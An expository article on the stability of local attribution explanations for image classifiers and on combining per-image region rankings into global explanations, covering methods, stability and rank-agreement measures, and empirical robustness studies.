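# Stability of local explanations across similar images, and global explanations built by combining their rankings

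## What is a local explanation of an image classifier, and what would a global one add?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number, usually a probability, for each category on a fixed list. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph with an acoustic guitar in it and got 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Those numbers don't show which part of the photograph produced them. The network's internal weights don't help much either, since there are far too many for a person to read.

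A local explanation is meant to fill that gap for one image at a time. The relevant kind here is a local attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output for that image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the scores relative to a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as an all-black image. Crediting a part with an effect means comparing the output with what it would have been without that part, so researchers have to decide how to represent its absence. They also have to choose which output to explain, because the guitar photograph has one attribution for "electric guitar" and a different one for "Labrador". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, says researchers should report the chosen output, the unit that receives a score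 and the baseline, among other items.

In face verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The model turns each face into a long list of numbers, and the system compares the two lists. The model has no categories, so an attribution for a single face explains these numbers instead of a class probability.

### Four ways to get the scores

**Integrated Gradients.** A pixel's gradient measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. It can miss an important input when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore go from a black image to the real one in small steps (20 to 300 are usually enough), average each pixel's gradients along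 the way, and multiply that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the real and black images. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. One drawback is that a pixel that is already black in the real image scores zero, whatever its role in the picture.

**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network processes an image through layers of feature maps, which are grids recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the last such layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is coarse, a 14 × 14 grid for some standard networks. It can locate a cat without making clear why the network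 predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar-looking pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels were present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each superpixel's score is its fitted coefficient. Because the masks are random, a second run can give a different explanation for the same image. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show an example with 16,384 masked copies per run where the overlap between two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

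**KernelSHAP**, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores image regions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A region's score is the change in the model's output when that region is added to the image, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, because even 13 regions have 8,192 combinations of present and absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-type regression gives the same values if it uses a particular set of weights and drops the penalty on complicated explanations. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to a known total, which here is the difference between the model's output and a base value.

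These methods can disagree even when each works correctly, so a ranking of what matters in an image depends on the method used. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley approach gives each input half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

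### From pixel scores to a ranking of regions

Integrated Gradients returns a score for every pixel, so even a 100 × 100 picture gets ten thousand scores. Researchers usually pool these into regions, such as grid cells, superpixels, or named parts like the eyes, because pixel scores are noisy and hard to interpret. *XRAI* (2019) describes pixel-level scores from Integrated Gradients as unreliable and adds them up over image segments instead. Doh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) object in *Found in Translation* that a pixel heatmap leaves the user to work out what the bright patches mean.

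Pooling has its own drawbacks. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) warns that summaries by region may leave out important details. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) average the pixel scores within each segment before dropping the sign, so positive and negative scores in the same segment cancel out. They do this deliberately, because it ranks segments with a consistent signal higher. But a segment where strong evidence for and against a class balances then looks the same as a segment with no effect.

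In an earlier paper by the same group, *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) used Google's MediaPipe software to place landmarks on a face and joined them into 13 areas, including the background. If the model represents a face by 512 numbers, KernelSHAP gives each area 512 scores, one for its effect on each number. The researchers dropped the signs and added each area's scores to get one total. Sorting the totals gives a per-image ranking, which lists the areas of one image from most to least important.

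With three regions and invented scores, three photographs might look like this:

| Photograph | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Per-image ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.11 | eyes, nose, mouth |
| B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 | eyes, nose, mouth |
| C | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.12 | eyes, mouth, nose |

A and B have the same ranking, although the eyes count five times as much as the nose in A and the two are nearly equal in B. A and C have almost the same scores, but their rankings differ. Near ties like these occur in practice. Hinns and Martens found no statistically significant difference between the average ranks of the ears and the head across 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, but any ordered list has to put one ahead of the other.

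The ranking also omits the sign of each region's effect. Doh and colleagues discard it on purpose because, in face verification, any change to the numbers that represent a face matters, whichever direction it goes. The loss is more serious for an ordinary classifier, since a region that strongly lowers the probability of "wolf" would rank near the top alongside one that strongly raises it.

Scores are converted to ranks because their raw sizes aren't comparable across inputs. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) deals with text classifiers, but its reasoning also applies to images. When scores have to add up to roughly the model's output, their size depends on how high that output was and how many features share it, so a score of 0.2 may be large in one explanation and middling in the next. The paper suggests that a feature's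 importance relative to the others in the same input may be more informative than its absolute score. Ranks keep that relative order but discard the sizes of the scores, which is reasonable as long as that loss is kept in mind.

### What a global explanation would add

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across a whole dataset or class. "The eyes mattered most in this photograph" is a local explanation, and no single photograph can establish the global one, "This model mostly relies on the eyes." Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a lot globally and hardly at all for a particular input, or the other way round.

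Auditors want global statements because they are looking for shortcuts, cases where a model gets the right answer by using an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. At first, ten people trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the LIME explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

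Developers have a more practical interest, since they need to know what to fix and test accuracy can mislead them. Ribeiro and colleagues give another example, a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly thanks to header words like "Posting", but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version without many of those words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the model that did worse on the web pages.

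Reading many local explanations more or less worked in the husky experiment, where the shortcut determined nearly every prediction, but real shortcuts can be rarer. For example, Hinns and Martens cite the image dataset PASCAL VOC, in which about 20% of the horse training images carried a watermark that models learned to use. If a shortcut affects 1% of images, a person who reads 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has about a 60% chance of seeing no affected image. A sample of thousands would almost certainly include affected images, but the reader would still have to notice the pattern, remember it and count how often it occurs. According to Hinns and Martens, even when a model uses a shortcut consistently, the explanation for a given image may not reveal it.

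Some methods produce a global explanation directly, for instance by measuring how sensitive a network is to a concept that people have defined beforehand. Hinns and Martens note that these methods typically need special datasets or a retrained model. Local attributions need neither, so it is tempting to compute many of them and combine the results.

### Why the regions have to line up

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel, the simplest way to combine them, fails because a pixel position has no fixed meaning. The pixel 80 rows down and 60 across may fall on an eye in one photograph and on a curtain in the next. Hinns and Martens make the same point about an existing method that groups heatmaps by similarity. They argue that if a watermark appears in different corners of different images, the method would probably return a separate group for each corner, with nothing in the output to show that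 the groups share the same watermark.

Superpixels don't solve this, because the seventh superpixel of one image doesn't correspond to the seventh of another. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried to extend LIME from explaining single predictions to explaining whole models. Text was easy because the word "Posting" is the same word in every document. For images, they needed features that could be compared across superpixels. They suggested colour histograms as one option and left the problem for future work.

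The comparison requires aligned regions, in which the same label refers to the same thing in every image. Facial landmarks provide them for faces. For other objects, Hinns and Martens used a segmentation model that finds parts by name. They gave it twelve part names per class, which ChatGPT had proposed and they had edited.

Alignment is never perfect, and it involves human choices. Doh and colleagues report that MediaPipe's regions match less well as head poses diverge, so their method works best on front-facing photographs. In the 2025 paper they tried three ways of dividing the face, two with 13 parts and one with 30. One division treats both eyes as a single region, while another splits them into two regions that are ranked against each other. Regions can't capture some features at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone is everywhere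 in the image, so no list of parts could explain the prediction.

Once the regions are aligned across images, the per-image rankings contain the same items and can be combined. Doh and colleagues combined theirs because the important parts of the face differed from one photograph to another, especially for one of their two models. They computed rankings for 200 photographs and merged them with a voting rule. The credibility of such a merged ranking depends on whether similar images get similar explanations from the same model and method, and whether combining those explanations gives a reliable account of what the model uses in general.

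## What does it mean for explanations to be stable across similar images?

Researchers use "stability" for several properties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. The model and the attribution method stay fixed, and only the image changes. This is the property that matters when applying one image's explanation to similar images.

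Other papers keep the image fixed and run a randomized method such as LIME on it several times. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, call a method stable if its ranking stays the same across these runs. They ran each method 50 times per input on tabular data and measured how far down the ranking the features' scores stayed clearly apart. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, instead retrain the model without a given image and check whether that image's explanation changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also uses "stability" for rankings that stay the same after retraining.

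A method can have one of these properties and lack another. Grad-CAM has no random step, so it returns the same map every time for a given image and model, but its maps for two nearly identical photographs may still differ. With LIME, part of the difference between two images' explanations is sampling noise, which a researcher has to average out over several runs before attributing any remaining difference to the images. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper on medical imaging, argues that a claim of stability is justified only if it names the attribution method, because a result for one method doesn't apply to another.

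### What counts as a similar image

The "similar" image is most commonly the same picture with a little noise added, often too little for a person to notice. Researchers usually also require the model's prediction to stay the same, because an explanation of "wolf" need not match an explanation of "husky". Face verification has no predicted class, so a researcher would need a substitute for this requirement, such as keeping only the altered photographs that the system still matches to the original.

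Someone might also shift the picture a few pixels to the left or save it as a more compressed file. A shift complicates the comparison, because the explanation ought to move with the picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, therefore shift the original heatmap in the same way as the image and compare the result with the heatmap of the shifted image. They average the similarity over many shifts, and a score of 1 means that the heatmap always moved exactly with the image. The test only makes sense for a model whose output doesn't depend on the shift. Scores for named regions, such as the eyes, are easier to compare because the names stay the same when the picture moves.

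Two images can also be similar in how the model represents them. A neural network turns an image into a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called its internal representation, and two images are similar in this sense if those numbers are close. This similarity need not match what a person sees. For example, a faint change in the pixels can change the internal numbers a lot without changing the predicted class.

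In the loosest sense, two images are similar if they are different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two pandas or two front-facing portraits. Fel and colleagues say that trustworthy explanations for correctly classified pandas should all highlight the black area around the eyes. But they don't test this by comparing heatmaps of different pandas, because pixel positions don't correspond across photographs. Using regions that do correspond across photographs removes much of this difficulty.

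A global explanation depends on this last kind of similarity, where explanations are least certain to agree. A face model might rely on the eyes in most portraits but on the mouth when the person wears sunglasses, and both explanations would be right. So a method that passes a noise test may still give different rankings for different portraits.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by comparing how far the explanation moves with how far the image moves:

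L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is an altered copy. Their attributions, e(x) and e(x′), are lists of scores. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The top of the fraction is the distance between the two explanations, and the bottom is the distance between the two images. ε sets the size of the neighbourhood, and "max" is the largest ratio for any altered copy in it.

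Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each moves the image by 0.1. If the scores for eyes, nose and mouth then go from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the explanation moves by about 0.14, so the ratio is about 1.4. The name comes from Lipschitz functions, whose outputs never move more than a fixed multiple of the distance their inputs move. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local version because nobody expects two very different images to share an explanation.

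Finding the maximum is hard because there are infinitely many altered copies, and each needs its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it using at most 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The true maximum may be higher than the search found. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few images.

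They also propose a version that needs less computation, which uses real test examples within distance ε as the neighbours, and they applied it to a table of criminal justice records. It probably suits photographs less well, since two photographs of a dog are rarely close pixel by pixel.

The estimate is hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value is ideal in general, and they use the estimate only to compare methods. But this comparison depends on the scale of the scores. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, its ratio would be ten times higher, but its rankings would stay the same. The estimate is also based on the worst neighbour, while someone combining explanations from a whole dataset probably cares at least as much about the typical one.

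### When the model itself changes quickly

A more serious objection is that a correct explanation can score very badly on stability. For example, a model might return the larger of its two inputs, with the gradient used as the explanation. At inputs (0.51, 0.50), the output depends only on the first input, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), the gradient is (0, 1). Both explanations are correct, and the output is 0.51 both times, but the explanation changes by 1.41 while the inputs change by 0.014, a ratio of 100.

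Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with the relevant noise differing from image to image, and ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. They answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to see everything that influenced the output, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data wants only the parts that the model uses consistently. An auditor looking for shortcuts is closer to someone debugging the model, so the auditor needs to know about instability that comes from the model.

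Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, reply to the objection by changing what goes under the fraction. They first express the change in the explanation as a percentage of each original score, so that methods with large and small scores become comparable. They then divide it by one of three quantities:

- **Relative input stability** divides by the percentage change in the input.
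- **Relative representation stability** divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation.
- **Relative output stability** divides by the change in the model's raw output scores, before the model converts them into a prediction.

Each measure takes the largest ratio among neighbours with the same predicted class, and higher values mean less stability. The explanation may change a lot without getting a bad score if the internal representation also changes a lot. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures only on tabular data, but researchers have since used them on images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both relative input stability and the local Lipschitz estimate, and notes that only the relative measure corrects for scale.

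The correction doesn't always help. In the example with two inputs, the output is 0.51 both times, so relative output stability would divide by a number close to zero and still give a terrible score. Relative representation stability could give a better one if the network's internal values differ depending on which input is larger. Percentages are also a problem when the original score is zero, as it is for every black pixel under Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

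For image classifiers, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, instead treat each explanation as a forecast of how the output will change near its own image. The forecast is the model's output for that image plus the sum of each pixel's score times the change in that pixel. For two neighbouring images, they compare the two forecasts for the image halfway between them. Their measure, Local Surrogate Stability, is the largest disagreement divided by the distance between the images. In the example, the halfway point is (0.505, 0.505) and both forecasts are 0.505, so the disagreement is zero and the correct explanation passes. One weakness is that the forecast treats scores as slopes, which suits gradients better than Grad-CAM.

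The share of the instability that comes from the model varies. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove guarantees for several methods, including SHAP, which imply that smoother models lend themselves to more stable explanations. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), reports that most of the methods tested were unstable even when the model was stable.

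### How far two rankings agree

All these measures compare scores, but images with closer scores can have less similar rankings. In the invented table of three photographs above, A's scores are 25 times further from B's than from C's, yet A has the same ranking as B and a different one from C. Anyone who plans to combine rankings therefore needs to measure how well the rankings agree.

**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings of the same regions. It is the number of pairs of regions that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

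**Spearman's correlation** uses the distance each region moves between the two rankings. With n regions, and d for that distance, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)). It has the same range as tau, but squaring gives one long move more weight than several short ones that add up to the same distance. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, prefer tau for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to small swaps.

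**Top-k Jaccard overlap** is the number of regions that appear in both top-k lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Rankings below the first k places don't affect it.

Two rankings can look fairly similar or quite different depending on the measure, as A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D show. Four regions make six pairs, and only B and C change order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. B and C each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. The top-2 lists are A, B and A, C, which share one region out of three, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.33.

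The location of the swap matters too. The table compares A, B, C, D with three other rankings, each of which swaps one pair of neighbours:

| Other ranking | Kendall's tau | Spearman | Top-1 Jaccard | Top-2 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Tau and Spearman's correlation each have the same value in every row, although replacing the most important region is a bigger change than swapping the last two. The top-2 overlap doesn't show that the most important region has changed either. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) addresses this by reporting top-k overlap, tau for all the features, and tau for the top k.

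The gap between measures also appears in real data. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of attack detection in tabular network data, reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a mean top-5 overlap of 0.87 for the same decision tree's explanations. An overlap of 0.87 would result if the top five features matched exactly in 60% of comparisons and differed by one feature in the other 40%, which a reader who saw only the correlation would probably not expect.

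**Kendall's W** measures how closely any number of rankings agree. It is calculated from the sum of each region's positions across all the rankings. The more the rankings agree, the further apart these totals are. With m rankings of n regions, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W runs from 0, when all the totals are equal, to 1, when all the rankings are identical.

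For the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, the rank totals are 2, 5, 5 and 8, so S is 18 and W is 0.90. This is weaker agreement than it seems, because two unrelated rankings have a W of 0.5 on average. For 200 unrelated rankings the average is 0.005, so W is only meaningful alongside the number of rankings.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz estimate of zero and a tau of 1 between any two images (as long as it broke ties the same way each time). But it would be useless, because it would return that heatmap for any model.

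Xu-Darme and colleagues tested Fake-CAM, a method that marks the top-left corner of every image as unimportant and everything else as important. On 50 test images, it got a perfect 0.00 on the Lipschitz measure but the worst result of the nine methods on Local Surrogate Stability (3.70 with random noise). A measure that takes the model's behaviour into account can therefore detect a constant map like this one.

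Fake-CAM also got a perfect score on average drop, a common test of faithfulness that hides the unimportant parts of an image and checks how far the model's output falls. Fake-CAM marks almost the whole image as important, so the test hides almost nothing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes more generally that different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently.

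Less extreme versions of the problem are more likely in practice. SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad's explanations can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by twice the size of the noise. Doubling the noise halves that limit without changing the model. The heatmap then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area around the image, so it may be less accurate for the image itself.

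Stability can still add something to an explanation that does depend on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a person learns about a model from an explanation. The person starts with a set of functions that the model could be, given its prediction for one input, and the explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set is strictly less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of a set's complexity.

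A plain gradient fails this test when the model could be any differentiable function. Someone could give any such function the same gradient at the input by changing it only in a tiny area around that input. The gradient at one point therefore gives no information about the model's behaviour even a short distance away.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations are informative if they come with a guarantee that, within some radius of the input, explanations never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. They assume that the model's gradients stay below some limit, that the input space is closed and bounded, that inputs can occur anywhere in it, and that it contains the whole neighbourhood within that radius. Limiting the gradients isn't enough without the guarantee.

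This argument supports stability, but it applies only narrowly to images. The proof covers plain gradients, and Günther and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients might behave differently. They work with tabular data, and the assumption that inputs can occur anywhere fits photographs badly, since almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static. An explanation also counts as "informative" if it narrows the possibilities at all, even by a tiny amount. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of points in the neighbourhood, so a test on 50 altered copies of an image can find a violation but can't rule one out.

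## How much do explanations change when an image is slightly altered?

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice can give an image a very different attribution map without changing its predicted class. They said much of this fragility comes from the networks themselves. They warned people to use explanations with caution, but didn't conclude that explanations are meaningless. They chose their changes to disturb the explanation, so the result doesn't show how much explanations usually change when a photograph is slightly altered.

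### Ordinary changes to a photograph

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tests how stable explanations are under changes that a camera or file format might cause. It uses five altered copies of each image: one rotated by 15 degrees, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, one made 1.5 times brighter, one with added random noise, and one saved as a heavily compressed JPEG. It explains the original and each copy with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley-style scores from gradients at random points between a baseline and the image.

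The experiment used about 70,000 images from the datasets ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and MS COCO (scenes with several objects). Three of the four networks tested are convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny). The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

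Before comparing two explanations, they checked that the network still predicted the same class, and discarded the pair if it didn't. This removed most of the data:

| Change | Pairs kept, average | Pairs kept, highest for any network and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| Shift | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Noise | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 11.7% |

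Without the filter, a test of shifted images would almost always compare explanations of two different classes. FASS reports how many comparisons the filter removes, but we can't tell how far the stability scores would fall without it, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give scores only for the pairs they kept.

The set-up accounts for some of these losses. The CIFAR-10 pictures were enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across and given to networks trained on ImageNet's categories. For COCO, each network got a new final layer with 80 outputs but no training on COCO, so those outputs were presumably close to arbitrary. The ImageNet results are therefore the most informative.

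The figures for kept pairs also conflict. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs were kept on average across networks and changes, but even the highest values in the table average 40.8%. They also say that at least 553 pairs were kept for every combination of network, dataset, method and change, but 0.6% of their 40,000 ImageNet photographs is 240. The percentages are probably best treated as rough.

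They compared each remaining pair of explanations in three ways. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness and pattern of the two heatmaps in small windows, and gives 1 for identical maps. Spearman's correlation compares the order of all the scores, and the Jaccard overlap compares the 100 highest. These are the ImageNet averages:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
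| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The Spearman column here uses the ordinary scale from −1 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 on which two unrelated rankings get 0.5, so Integrated Gradients gets 0.60 and LIME gets 0.58. They call the Integrated Gradients result moderate, and they argue that LIME preserves the order of importance fairly well even though its heatmaps shift. Neither description fits the values on the ordinary scale, which are low enough that the order of the scores before the change gives little information about the order after it.

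Grad-CAM does far better and had the highest overall score for every network on every dataset. Its low resolution probably helps. In the convolutional networks, it computes a 7 × 7 grid and stretches it over the image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a 20-pixel shift moves an object by less than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar similarly suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small changes. Even so, an overlap of 0.31 means only about 48 of the 100 highest values are the same before and after.

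The top-100 overlap is a harsh test, because 100 values are less than 0.1% of the 150,528 in each heatmap, which has one for each colour channel of each pixel. It is also an odd test for LIME, which gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. With about 100 superpixels per image, the top 100 values will usually all come from one superpixel.

The type of change made less difference than the method. FASS averages the three measures into one score, using the rescaled Spearman values. Without LIME, this score was 0.50 for rotations and shifts, 0.56 for brightness and noise, and 0.58 for JPEG compression. Almost no shifted or brightened pairs passed the filter, so the first two scores mainly compare rotation with noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge.

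They conclude that tests using only noise overestimate stability. That may be true, but their measures compare the two heatmaps position by position, even after a rotation, so an explanation that turned exactly with the dog would get a lower stability score. Moving the original heatmap along with the image, as Crabbé and van der Schaar do, would separate this misalignment from a real change in what the explanation highlights.

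### Natural noise and crafted changes in medical images

A change designed to disturb an explanation is a harder test than an ordinary camera fault, and a method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran both tests on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They used eight explanation methods for four convolutional networks and two others for four transformers.

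The natural noise was lower contrast, JPEG compression, or speckle, a grainy noise that comes from sensors and electronics. The crafted changes, made to 100 images per method, were too small to see and had to leave the prediction the same.

They measured SSIM and the distance between heatmaps, and added their own measure that tolerates small movements. To calculate it, they average each heatmap over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, rescale the scores to add up to 1, and subtract the difference between the two resulting distributions (their Jensen–Shannon divergence) from 1. Identical maps get 1, but two unrelated maps can get well above 0 if both spread their weight over the whole image, because much of that weight will overlap.

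Two methods stood out for the convolutional networks: SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting of the feature maps. For ResNet-50 on skin photographs, the results were:

| Change | Grad-CAM++, spatial agreement | Grad-CAM++, SSIM | SmoothGrad, spatial agreement | SmoothGrad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
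| Speckle | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Crafted | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++ was more stable under natural noise and lost much of its stability under crafted changes. SmoothGrad gave nearly the same result in every row. Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but they consider Grad-CAM++ better under natural noise if only the location of the highlighted areas matters.

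This choice depends on both the network and the measure. On ConvNeXt with lower contrast, SmoothGrad had an SSIM of 0.82 and Grad-CAM++ 0.58, while on ResNet-50 Grad-CAM++ had the higher SSIM. SmoothGrad usually had the smaller distance between heatmaps, even where Grad-CAM++ did better on the other two measures.

For the transformers, AttnLRP's explanations were more stable than LibraGrad's under crafted changes. AttnLRP passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, while LibraGrad corrects the gradients inside a transformer. Under natural noise, neither method was more stable on every measure. With JPEG compression on one transformer, LibraGrad had higher spatial agreement (0.79 against 0.59), but AttnLRP had higher SSIM (0.76 against 0.42).

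Only the lower-contrast results come close to holding the prediction fixed. ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin photographs was 0.91 originally and 0.90 with lower contrast, but it fell to 0.77 with JPEG compression and 0.73 with speckle. The network's predictions must have changed for many of the compressed and speckled images, and Repetto and colleagues don't mention removing such images from the natural-noise tests. Some of the lower agreement in those rows may therefore be because the explanations correctly changed with the predictions.

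Testing with natural noise also covers only a few of the ways an image could change. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* therefore supplements its random-noise test with a search for damaging changes. It reports that its method was about 90 times more stable than the next best on ImageNet. That result comes from the method's inventors, and a stability score this good should be accompanied by a test of faithfulness.

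### Does a movement of a few pixels count as a failure?

Suppose the highest scores in a photograph of a flower all move two pixels to the left but stay on the same petal. A person would call the two explanations the same, but a measure that matches individual pixels could report almost no overlap. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this happens often enough to make explanations seem more fragile than they are. They found that, with the usual measures, random noise can appear to damage explanations as much as a change designed to do so.

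They propose measures that allow for small shifts between heatmaps. A top pixel in one heatmap counts as matched if it lies within a few pixels of any top pixel in the other. Before computing rank correlations, they replace each score with the average of the scores around it.

They also change how the top pixels are chosen, because the highest scores are often concentrated in one small part of the object. They pick the pixel with the highest score, exclude its neighbours, and repeat this with the remaining pixels until they have enough.

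The effect is large. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the overlap between the top pixels of Integrated Gradients before and after a crafted change was about 40%. Allowing a movement of one pixel raised one version of the measure to more than 90%. For ImageNet photographs with random noise, they compared the top 1,000 pixels on a ResNet-50:

| Method | Exact match | Within three pixels | Within three pixels, spread-out selection |
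|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

DeepLIFT scores each input by comparing the network's internal values with their values for a baseline.

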